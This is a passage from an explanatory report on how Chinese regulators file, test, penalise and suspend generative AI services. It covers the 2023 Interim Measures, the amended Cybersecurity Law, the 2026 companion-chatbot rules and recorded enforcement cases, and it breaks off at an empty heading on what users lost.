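# Chinese regulators' power to suspend generative AI services and how it is used

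## Which AI services are covered and who regulates them

Chinese regulators can order the provider of a public generative AI service, such as a chatbot or image generator, to correct a fault, suspend some or all of the service, or close it. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 21 first applies the penalties in older statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, according to the translation in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Where those statutes don't cover a violation, regulators may warn the provider, criticise it publicly or set a deadline for corrections. If the provider refuses to make the corrections, or the circumstances are serious, regulators order it to suspend the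 service.

Regulators also control services before launch. In practice, a company must have a public model reviewed by the internet regulator and receive a filing number before opening the service, and services without a number are the easiest to remove. Some services disappear without a published order because an app store delists them or the company switches them off. When a headline says an AI service was "taken offline", it therefore helps to know whether the Interim Measures apply to it and which filings it needed.

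### The regulators

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, is the lead regulator of generative AI. It is both a state agency and a Communist Party office, and its website carries both names. The CAC adopted the Interim Measures at an internal meeting on 23 May 2023 with the consent of six other bodies, according to the order printed in the Chinese text, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). The six were the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the National Radio and Television Administration, and the Ministries of Education, Science and Technology, Industry and Information Technology, and Public Security.

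Article 16 lets each of these bodies act within its own duties, so a notice about an AI service may come from the police or the industry ministry. It also includes the press and publication authorities, which did not sign the order.

The CAC's provincial and city offices do much of the daily work. They receive applications, test models before the national office sees them, and keep their own lists. Shanghai's list of locally registered services reached 211 on 3 August 2026, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

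### Public services, internal tools and unreleased models

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

The rules clearly cover public chatbots such as Baidu's Ernie Bot. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) records that Ernie Bot was fully open to the public by September 2023, after a filing and government approval. The rules do not cover an assistant built on the same kind of model that a bank gives its own staff, so long as customers cannot use it. They also exclude any model that a laboratory has trained but not released, however capable it is, which limits their value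 as an emergency control.

The CAC's April 2023 draft had a broader scope than the final rules. *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), an analysis by 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) for the law firm Han Kun, attributes the change to public comments. In their view, the exemption for research greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development, and the exemption for internal use reassured companies that wanted to connect a model to their office work.

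Whether the Interim Measures cover a piece of software can depend on who is allowed to use it. *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) warns against assuming that a research prototype, an institution's internal assistant and a public legal question-answering service share one regulatory category. A bank's internal assistant would come under the Interim Measures on the day the bank opened it to customers. A trial with a few thousand invited outsiders is harder to classify, because Article 22 defines "provider" and "user" but not "the public".

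Article 22 also counts as a provider anyone who offers a service through a programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another company's model. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to notify other bodies to take "technical measures" against it, which for a foreign website would ordinarily mean blocking.

### Article 17 and the three procedures

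Article 17 puts further duties on services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, found that the regulations do not explicitly define this phrase, and that in practice the filing duty reaches all public-facing AI services, including image generators and APIs open to users. The wording suggests a narrower group, such as forums and social networks. Current practice would therefore cover a public recipe chatbot, although its developer might reasonably argue that it has no capacity for social mobilisation.

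A provider that meets the test must carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions". It must also file its algorithm under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that selects and ranks what users see online. According to Pi and colleagues, providers must report a change within ten working days and cancel the filing within twenty working days of ending a recommendation service.

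Regulators have developed three procedures from this short article, which news reports often confuse. The oldest is the algorithm registry. The 2022 rules created it, and later rules on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media such as deepfakes) amended it, according to Matt Sheehan's 2024 account for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Companies register online by submitting their details, a self-assessment and a summary for publication. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 entities in the registry by November 2025, about two-thirds of them generative AI services.

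The filing of a generative model (*bei'an*) is heavier. Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a city guide for companies, sets out the steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial CAC office and obtains a form.
2. It assesses its own model and prepares the papers, which include its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
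3. It submits these with test accounts, so that officials can use the model themselves.
4. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model. If the model fails, the company adjusts it and applies again.
5. The national CAC carries out its own review of the papers and the technology. It then issues a number or sends the company back to the start.

Registration (*dengji*) is for an application that calls a model someone has already filed. Local offices handle registration. The company does not have to submit a security assessment report, and it receives an "online number" instead of a filing number.

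English-language reports use "registered" for all three systems. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) says 302 services were "registered" with the CAC by December 2024, but 302 is the total for filings. The AI company DeepSeek appears in two of the systems. It has two entries in the algorithm registry, and *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (China Daily, 2025) names it among the filed services.

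### What a provider must test

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details of the security assessment and took effect on 1 November 2025. The introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links the standard to filing and registration. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard, so some of the companies under review helped to set the assessment criteria.

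| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
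| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Seventeen concern discrimination or content contrary to "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power. The others include infringement of intellectual property, invasion of privacy and, for sensitive uses such as medical information, gross inaccuracy. The provider draws its questions from a bank of at least 2,000, with at least 50 for each of the seventeen risks and at least 20 for each of the others, and updates the bank at least monthly. A provider may not use a source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

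A model can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. This limit is stricter than it seems because it applies to the model's raw output, before keyword filters and other software clean it up. The Guangzhou guide calls for test accounts both with and without those added filters.

A company could pass the first of the two refusal tests by making its model decline every political question. The second test guards against this by using a bank of questions the model should answer, on China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs". In a sample of 300, the model may refuse no more than 15.

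It is uncertain how strictly officials apply these requirements. CSET doubts that the more stringent ones are enforceable, given the competition and the speed of new releases in the Chinese industry, and Pi and colleagues question whether the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. A filing number is stronger evidence that a model passed a review than of how the model behaves a year and several updates later.

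### How many services have filed

The latest official totals are 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. There were 64 filed services in December 2023, by Cui's figures.

The earlier rows below come from reports of CAC announcements. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) covers 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers January and February, and a later Digital Policy Alert entry covers March and April. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) covers May and June, and its *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) covers July and August. The March–April totals are sums.

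| Period | New filings | Total filed | New registrations | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| Jan–Feb 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| Mar–Apr 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| May–Jun 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| Jul–Aug 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| Sep–Oct 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

The additions match the CAC's November totals exactly, so either no provider cancelled a filing in those ten months or the CAC does not subtract cancellations. The second seems more likely. If so, the total can't be used to work out how many services are still running or have closed.

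Registrations are now growing faster than filings. Each registered application depends on a filed model, often another company's, so suspending one widely used model could interrupt many applications whose providers had broken no rules. The latest batch of filings included one humanlike interaction service. Separate interim measures (the "companion rules" below) have applied since 15 July 2026 to services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction.

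### Whether filing is a licence

On paper, the filing is not a permit. Article 17 requires an assessment and a filing, while Article 23 separately requires providers to obtain any administrative permits required by other laws. The 2022 rules, which Article 17 follows, even allow a provider to file up to ten working days after launching the service.

Scholars disagree about whether the process amounts to licensing in practice. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an essay on the algorithm registry, presents two views. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence. Sheehan concluded that regulators had begun to treat the process more like a licensing regime.

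Pi and colleagues take a view similar to Sheehan's. They class the Chinese system as pre-market approval and note that the rounds of consultation and testing with local offices have no explicit basis in law. The Guangzhou procedure supports their classification, since a company gets no number until the national CAC is satisfied. Zhang's description fits local registration better, where an application relies on a model that has already passed. For a company launching its own model, filing works as a licence, though regulators grant it often. Beijing alone had 216 filed models by February 2026, and the average wait there had fallen to two months, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The lack of formal rules mostly hurts applicants, because the Interim Measures list no grounds on which the CAC may refuse a filing and set no deadline for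 its decision.

A missing filing number is also the simplest violation to prove, because officials only need to check whether the service is on a published list. To act against a service over harmful answers, they have to collect the answers, decide that they are illegal and judge whether the provider did enough to prevent them. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires live services to display the model's name and number prominently, so users, competitors and app stores can also check whether a service has filed.

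Pi and colleagues report that some app stores now ask for an algorithm registration number before listing a new app. Stores were already checking paperwork before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, a leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps. In its explanation to developers, quoted in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), the store cited missing operating permits and did not complain about what the apps had generated.

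## How a case moves from a violation to a suspension

A typical case starts when regulators find a problem or receive a complaint. Officials inspect the service, may summon its managers, and then order the company to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the problem is serious, officials can suspend the service, and under some laws they can close it. No single law sets out this sequence. Officials draw the steps from the Interim Measures, the Cybersecurity Law and rules for particular kinds of service, and they can skip some steps.

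### Detection, inspection and summons

The provider has to act first. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to regulators. If a user is breaking the law through the service, the provider must respond with steps such as warning the user, limiting functions or suspending the user's access. A user who complains of being "suspended" may therefore mean that the provider suspended their account, not that regulators suspended the service.

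Article 18 also lets users complain directly to the authorities, and Article 15 requires providers to run a complaints channel.

Under Article 19, a provider being inspected must explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, and must supply technical help and data. Officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. The article does not give inspectors the power to suspend a service.

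The power to summon a company comes from Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law; the Interim Measures do not mention summonses. In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the article lets departments at provincial level or above summon a company's legal representative or chief manager when its network poses "relatively significant security risks" or has had a security incident. The company must then make the changes the departments require. Officials don't have to prove a violation first, and a summons by itself doesn't fine the company or stop the service.

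### Article 21 and the order to correct

Article 21's penalties apply only to violations that the older statutes and administrative regulations (rules made by the State Council, China's cabinet) do not cover. A provider that mishandles personal data would come under the older statutes, but one that breaches Article 8 by giving its data labellers vague instructions would probably come under Article 21, because the older statutes were not written with data labelling in mind.

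In these remaining cases, regulators order a suspension "if corrections are refused or the circumstances are serious", in AGORA's translation. A serious case can therefore lead to suspension before any correction deadline has passed. Article 21 does not define "serious" or limit how long a suspension can last. The order applies to "the related services", so a regulator could stop a company's image generator and leave its chatbot running. Article 21 sets no fines of its own and does not let regulators close a service permanently.

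A provider could argue that the Interim Measures cannot create a suspension penalty because they are only ministry-level rules. Where no law or administrative regulation exists, Article 13 of the Administrative Penalty Law lets ministries create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. Regulators could answer that the suspension is a corrective measure rather than a penalty.

A company can count as "refusing" to correct a violation without openly defying regulators. The Beijing police's guide to penalties under the old Cybersecurity Law, *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准*, prescribes an order to correct and a warning for a company that neglects its security duties without causing harm. The police fine the company if it ignores the order or breaks the rules again after they have told it what to fix. The guide covers network security and predates the 2026 amendment, but regulators applying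 Article 21 must make the same judgement about refusal.

Many cases do not need to go beyond correction. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金歆, 2026) describes a Beijing company's app with an AI avatar feature. The app recorded which other apps its users installed and deleted, and asked for storage access it did not need. Internet regulators ordered the company to correct the faults, warned it and fined it.

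For foreign services, Article 20 does not provide for a warning to the provider or a deadline to fix the violation, so users may find a service blocked without any published order against the company.

### The Cybersecurity Law since January 2026

For banned content, the most important existing statute is the Cybersecurity Law, which China's legislature amended in October 2025 with effect from 1 January 2026. Article 69 contains the main penalties. It applies to a network operator, a term that includes any provider of network services, that fails in either of these duties:

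- Under Article 49, it must stop and delete banned information that its users publish, keep records and report the matter.
- Under Article 52, it must stop and delete banned information when regulators tell it to, and keep records.

The old penalties in the table come from *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, a comparison by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and the new ones come from CSET.

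| Situation | Under the 2016 law | Since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator fails in its duty | Order to correct, warning, confiscation of illegal earnings | Order to correct, warning, public criticism and an optional fine of 50,000–500,000 yuan |
| It refuses to correct, or the circumstances are serious | Fine of 100,000–500,000 yuan; regulators could also halt the business, close the website or revoke licences | Fine of 500,000–2 million yuan; regulators may also suspend the business, close "websites or applications" or revoke licences |
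| The impact or consequences are exceptionally severe | No separate level | Fine of 2–10 million yuan, with suspension, closure or loss of a licence |

Ten million yuan is about $1.5 million. The managers and staff directly responsible also face fines of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan in serious cases and 200,000 to 1 million yuan in the most serious.

Regulators can now fine a company for a first failure without waiting for it to refuse an order. The amended law also explicitly lets them close an "application", which matters for AI services that people use mainly on their phones. 方禹 notes in *迈入"智能时代"新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变* that the amendment increases liability both for failing to monitor content and for failing to cooperate with regulators.

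Article 69 does not fit generative AI well. Article 49 concerns information that users publish, but a chatbot's answer comes from the provider's own system. Article 9 of the Interim Measures also treats the provider as the producer of that content. A company that itself publishes banned information falls under Article 71 of the Cybersecurity Law, which refers the case to other laws. The surest way to bring a chatbot under Article 69 is therefore through Article 52, when regulators tell the provider to stop the content and it fails to do so.

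The CAC's July 2026 draft revision of the Measures for Internet Information Services would bar internet access providers from serving any website or app that lacks an approval number from the telecoms authorities. Officials could then cut off an unapproved AI service through its access provider.

#### Whether suspension is mandatory in the gravest cases

In a Chinese penalty clause, the word 可以 ("may") makes an order optional. On 24 October 2025, a legislative committee recommended deleting "may" from a clause on suspension and closure, according to the committee report translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. But in the same page's translation of the adopted amendment, suspension or closure still "may be ordered" in the most serious cases.

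The recommendation alone doesn't establish the final wording, because NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a legislative history, lists another report on revisions three days later. But two other translations of the final text match the committee's recommendation. CSET's English version keeps "may" for serious cases and omits it for exceptionally severe ones. So does the machine translation into Japanese in *中国サイバーセキュリティ法の改正について* (2025), from the Japanese trade-security body CISTEC. The deletion of "may" therefore very probably survived, which would make some form of suspension, closure or licence loss mandatory in exceptionally severe cases.

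Regulators still have plenty of discretion in deciding whether the consequences were exceptionally severe and in choosing an order, which can range from pausing part of a business to revoking its operating licence.

#### The claim of a new "emergency power"

The law firm Haynes Boone, however, tells clients in *Strictest Amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law In Effect* (2026) that the amendment added an "emergency power" to shut down websites or apps when illegal acts have severe consequences "like massive data leakage".

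The text of the law does not support this. Article 61 sets fines as the penalty for large data leaks caused by a failure to protect a network. Library of Congress' *China* likewise describes the change to this article as an increase in fines. Article 69 contains the shutdown orders for banned content, and regulators could already close websites under the 2016 law. Article 69 also penalizes a company for something it has already failed to do, and does not allow officials to stop a dangerous system first and investigate afterwards. The law has separate provisions for network emergencies.

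### Suspension because of risk alone

Two earlier sets of rules also apply to many AI services. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, regulators can make a provider suspend "information updates" and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. They can do so only after a violation, and only if the provider refuses to correct it or the circumstances are serious.

The deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, allow regulators to act without establishing a violation. If they find that a service carries a relatively large information security risk, they may require the provider to suspend information updates, new account registrations or other related services. The provider must then remove the risk.

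This power probably reaches most public generative AI. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), lists text, speech, music and image generation among the technologies that the deep synthesis rules cover. The power is a better candidate for an emergency power than anything in the amended Cybersecurity Law, although it is limited to information security and to services already online.

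### The companion rules

The companion rules let regulators suspend a service earlier than the Interim Measures do. The CAC and four other bodies published them on 10 April 2026. They exclude customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the penalties that apply where other laws provide none:

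1. Regulators may warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the fault by a deadline. At this first step they may already suspend new sign-ups or the related services.
2. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, regulators may order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.
3. If the violation endangers people's life or health and causes harm, the fine may be 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

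The fines are small because a 2021 State Council notice on the Administrative Penalty Law limits those created by ministry rules to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where a violation endangers life and health and causes harm. A month without new users would probably cost a popular app more than either amount.

A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers matters such as training data, protection of minors and the handling of users in crisis. If the provider hasn't done one, the CAC may set a deadline and inspect its premises.

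Providers must also act on some risks without waiting for a regulator. When a user threatens suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. If the provider finds a major safety risk in its service, Article 24 requires it to act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service. It must give users advance notice of a closure where it can. A company that withdraws a companion feature, as some did in July 2026, may therefore be following the rules without having received an order.

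App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings before they list it. If they discover a violation, they must take action, such as issuing a warning or suspending or removing the app. Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law applies the same fines and closure orders to a store that knowingly keeps distributing an app with banned content.

### A worked example

Suppose a company launches a companion app without a safety assessment. The app reaches 120,000 monthly users, and its characters start producing content that Chinese law bans.

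1. **Discovery.** The company broke the companion rules at launch and again when it passed 100,000 monthly users. The provincial CAC office can inspect the company and set a deadline for the assessment. Article 14 of the Interim Measures separately requires the company to stop the banned content, correct the model and report the problem.
2. **App-store removal.** A store that notices the missing assessment can delist the app before regulators issue any order. Existing users may still be able to talk to its characters.
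3. **First orders.** Under the companion rules, regulators can warn the company and suspend new sign-ups or the service itself while it completes the assessment. There is no fine for the missing assessment at this step. Regulators can also demand, under Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law, that the company stop the banned content. If it fails to do so, they can fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.
4. **Refusal or a serious case.** The companion rules allow an order to stop the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Article 69 adds a fine of 500,000 to 2 million yuan for the content, and regulators may suspend the business or close the app.
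5. **Exceptionally severe consequences.** The fine for the content rises to between 2 million and 10 million yuan, and regulators must impose some form of suspension, closure or licence loss.

Article 29 of the Administrative Penalty Law forbids fining the same act twice and applies the higher fine where several rules overlap. Skipping an assessment and leaving banned content online are different acts, so regulators could probably fine the company for both. A company that refused to correct either violation would then face combined fines of between 510,000 and 2.1 million yuan. In the most serious case, the total could reach 10.1 million yuan, or 10.2 million if the missing assessment also led to harm to users' life or health.

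### Hearings, appeals and official discretion

Before imposing a penalty, regulators must tell the company the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and listen to the company's defence. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a company facing a large fine, loss of a licence, closure or an order to stop business may also request a hearing within five days of receiving notice. Once penalised, a company can generally ask a higher authority to review the decision within 60 days, a process called administrative reconsideration, or sue in court within six months.

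An appeal does not normally pause the penalty, so a company could win in court and still have lost months of business. In this industry, that may be long enough for competitors to take its users.

Companies have weaker procedural protections when regulators don't treat a measure as a penalty. Regulators might treat a temporary halt to new sign-ups as part of a correction, or a suspension under the deep synthesis rules as a response to risk, so the right to a hearing is less certain. If an app store delists an app or a company withdraws it after an informal conversation with officials, there may be no official decision to appeal.

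There is no publicly known court challenge to the suspension of a generative AI service in China. Companies have a practical reason to avoid one, since the CAC offices they would be suing also review their next model.

The law's broad terms give officials wide discretion. Article 61 gives the loss of critical infrastructure's main functions as an example of exceptionally severe consequences, but Article 69 gives no examples for banned content. An official could conceivably decide that a single widely shared political answer had such consequences. The order to correct raises a related concern. *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开*, a study of the crime of refusing to perform network security duties, criticises mechanically comparing an official order with what the company did, without asking what the underlying duty required or whether the company could have complied. The study concerns criminal cases,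 but a regulator deciding whether a provider has "refused" to correct a model could make the same mistake. A developer may be unable to guarantee that a model will never repeat a banned answer.

Officials and state media say the graded penalties limit excessive punishment. 李 and 陈 (2026), in the official newspaper *Legal Daily*, argue that higher maximum fines punish serious offenders, while the option of leniency avoids discouraging business with heavy punishment for small faults. 央视新闻 (2026), the state broadcaster's news service, reports that leniency encourages companies to correct faults promptly.

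The new Article 73 of the Cybersecurity Law allows leniency by applying the reductions and exemptions in the Administrative Penalty Law. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, authorities can reduce or waive penalties for minor or first violations, or where a company has taken corrective action. But Article 73 does little to help companies work out when a bad answer becomes "serious" or "exceptionally severe". Haynes Boone expects regulators to issue more detailed standards for using their discretion. A published guide to Article 69, like the one the Beijing police wrote for the old law, would make the boundary easier to predict.

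## What regulators have done since 2023

Published orders to stop a generative AI service are rare, and the known ones concern small operators. In the main published case against a large company, regulators summoned the company, ordered corrections and issued warnings. Companies themselves initiated the best-known shutdowns, those of companion chatbots in July 2026.

| Who acted | Date and service | Stated ground | What stopped | Did it return? |
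|---|---|---|---|---|
| App store | July 2023, nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps | Missing permits | New downloads | Unknown |
| Local regulator | 2024, Kaishanhou, a writing site | Banned content | Site updates and AI writing, for 15 days | Unknown |
| Local regulator | Mid-2024, a Chongqing studio's ChatGPT access | No safety assessment | ChatGPT access | No report of it |
| Local regulator | March 2026, a Wuxi company's application | No registration or safety evaluation | Nothing reported | – |
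| Local regulators | April 2026, ByteDance's Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng | Poor labelling of AI content | Nothing reported | – |
| Police | May 2026, a Shanghai reseller of foreign models | Illegally obtained access | The whole service | No report of it |
| Company | June 2026, Tencent's Yuanbao | Unknown | Custom characters | No report of it |
| Company | July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen | Unknown | Custom characters and other agent functions | No report of it |
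| Company | July 2026, ByteDance's Doubao | "Product adjustment" | Custom characters | Not by September |
| Company | July 2026, Yunwu API, a reseller | Expired supplier contract | Foreign models | No report of it |

Two episodes came before the Interim Measures took effect. In February 2023 ChatYuan, a chatbot from a Hangzhou start-up, went offline within days of its launch, after users shared its answers on political subjects. People who tried to open it in WeChat saw a message about suspected violations of the law, but no regulator is known to have published an order. The second episode was Apple's app-store removal of 31 July 2023.

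### Orders from local regulators

The clearest suspension order came in 2024 from Jiulongpo, a district of Chongqing. The district's internet office found that Kaishanhou (开山猴), an AI writing website, had generated banned content. Citing rules that included the Interim Measures, the office warned the company and ordered a 15-day suspension limited to the site's updates and its AI writing function.

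In another Chongqing case, from mid-2024, a studio ran more than ten websites that offered ChatGPT without a safety assessment. The city's CAC branch summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to disable access immediately, according to Feng in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*. It is unclear whether this was an order to correct or a suspension under Article 21, but the difference was small for the studio. A reseller could hardly put OpenAI's model through a Chinese security review, so the only practical way to correct the violation was to stop offering ChatGPT.

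Three other operators were penalised that year for failing to censor illegal content from generative AI. They ran an AI writing platform, a gaming site and a legal services site. Tech Edition's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland* reports that they faced "administrative punishment", including fines, business shutdowns or detention. This seems to be a list of what the term can cover, and it doesn't establish that any of the three sites closed.

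Regulators do not always order a service to stop when its paperwork is missing. In March 2026 the internet regulator in Wuxi, Jiangsu province, summoned a company that had neither registered its AI application nor carried out the required safety evaluations, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026). There is no report that the application went offline. Shanghai's regulator penalised three services in 2025 for failing to meet registration requirements, according to TechNode, which did not name them or specify the penalties.

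### ByteDance's labelling case

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the image and video generator Jimeng, and Maoxiang, an app for creating and chatting with AI characters. Inspectors had found that they did not effectively label AI-generated content. Labelling had become a priority as the volume of this content grew. People in China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as in 2024, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

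Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, reports that local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. The CAC based the case on the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labelling. Xinhua's English report lists "regulatory inquiries" instead of summonses.

Neither account mentions a suspension, and the three apps probably stayed online throughout. Maoxiang was certainly running by July, when ByteDance began directing Doubao users to it. On its own, the word "punished" in Xinhua's headline could easily be misread to mean that the apps were suspended.

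### Campaigns and the meaning of "dealt with"

The largest figures come from campaigns, in which the CAC gives local offices and platforms priorities for a few months and then publishes totals. TechNode reported that about 2,700 AI agents were removed in Shanghai during a 2025 campaign. The regulator's targets included tools that undress people in photographs, unauthorised cloning of faces and voices, and unregistered services.

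An "agent" in these notices is often a character or assistant a user has built on a company's platform. Removing one is closer to deleting a social media post than to shutting down a chatbot. Doubao alone had more than 8 million agents in May 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

A larger national campaign began in April 2026. The figures for its first and second phases come from two CAC notices reproduced by Xinhua, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

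| | First phase (notice of 6 July) | Second phase (notice of 2 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Products "dealt with" | Over 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products | Over 2,400 websites, apps and similar services |
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts "dealt with" | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| AI goods taken off sale | Over 1,300 | Not given |
| Open-source datasets removed | 9 | Not given |

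The CAC used the verb *chuzhi* (处置, "dealt with" or "handled") for the products, which can mean anything from a correction to a closure. It used a more exact verb, *xiajia* (下架, "took off the shelf"), for the goods and datasets. The total of 14,000 combines different measures against very different products, so it is not a count of AI services that China suspended.

Local examples in the notices show that enforcement varied widely. In the first phase, Beijing's office took down a batch of AI apps, while Zhejiang's had companies improve their models' filtering and retest the models. In the second, Guangdong's office pressed the operators of individual apps to correct faults.

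The second notice also describes a group of platforms whose agents produced pornographic content. The CAC lists four possible measures for those that refuse to correct it: a warning, a fine, delisting or closure. It does not say which measure any platform received. It also masks the platforms' names, printing one as "N\*\*t", so an outsider can't easily check whether they are still running. Xinhua's English version, *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), keeps the vague "dealt with" for the 2,400 websites and apps but describes the published examples as "penalized".

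User-made agents may account for much of the first-phase total. On 26 June, Shanghai's internet office announced that it had removed more than 14,000 agents from platforms (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, in the state-run *Global Times*). Ten days later, the CAC gave almost the same number as the first-phase total for the whole country. If the national total includes Shanghai's agents, they make up nearly all of it, so it can include few complete services. But the two offices may have counted different things or used different dates.

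This could also explain why the total fell sharply in the second phase, when the CAC did not list agents among the products. The September figure was a running count, and adding it to July's would combine different categories.

Campaigns also affect services that are not counted in the totals. During the first phase, Huawei's app store began checking for generative AI filings and labels. By September, the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were retesting apps they had already listed.

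### The companion chatbots of July 2026

Tencent removed the custom-character feature from its assistant Yuanbao in June 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance followed in July, before or on the day the companion rules took effect on 15 July, as Stanciuc reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). ByteDance told Doubao users on 3 July that the feature would go offline on 15 July. Alibaba told Qwen users on 4 July that it would disable humanlike and user-made characters on 10 July and its other agent functions by 15 July.

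The assistants kept running. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), the withdrawn features were chatbots for role-playing, language practice and writing, not the newer agents that shop, make bookings or automate work.

#### Did the rules force the withdrawals?

Some headlines attributed the shutdowns directly to the state. The headline of Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) said Beijing had deleted people's AI boyfriends "overnight". But the article itself is an Associated Press report, also published as ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), which says the companies "pulled the plug" to comply with new restrictions. Stanciuc's *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (2026) likewise says the new rule "forced" the three companies to act.

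The timing strongly suggests that the rules were the trigger. They ban services that, in Sixth Tone's translation, "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", and a customisable romantic partner could easily do either.

But the rules do not ban companion services outright. ByteDance offered to move Doubao's characters to Maoxiang, which would make little sense if such characters had become illegal. The CAC has also accepted at least one humanlike interaction service for filing since then.

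The companies may have had commercial reasons too. ByteDance's notice cited only "product adjustment". Liu Dingding, an internet analyst quoted by Ma and Zhang, suggested that the companies wanted to reduce compliance risks and spend less on features with limited commercial prospects. Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June. Checking for minors and signs of dependence is probably much easier in a separate app for AI characters than in a general assistant of that size.

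Most likely, the rules made the feature expensive to keep, and the companies dropped it rather than adapt it. Officials may also have pressed them in private, but there is no public evidence of that. In either case, the companies withdrew the feature themselves and were free to decide how much time and data their users would get.

#### What users lost

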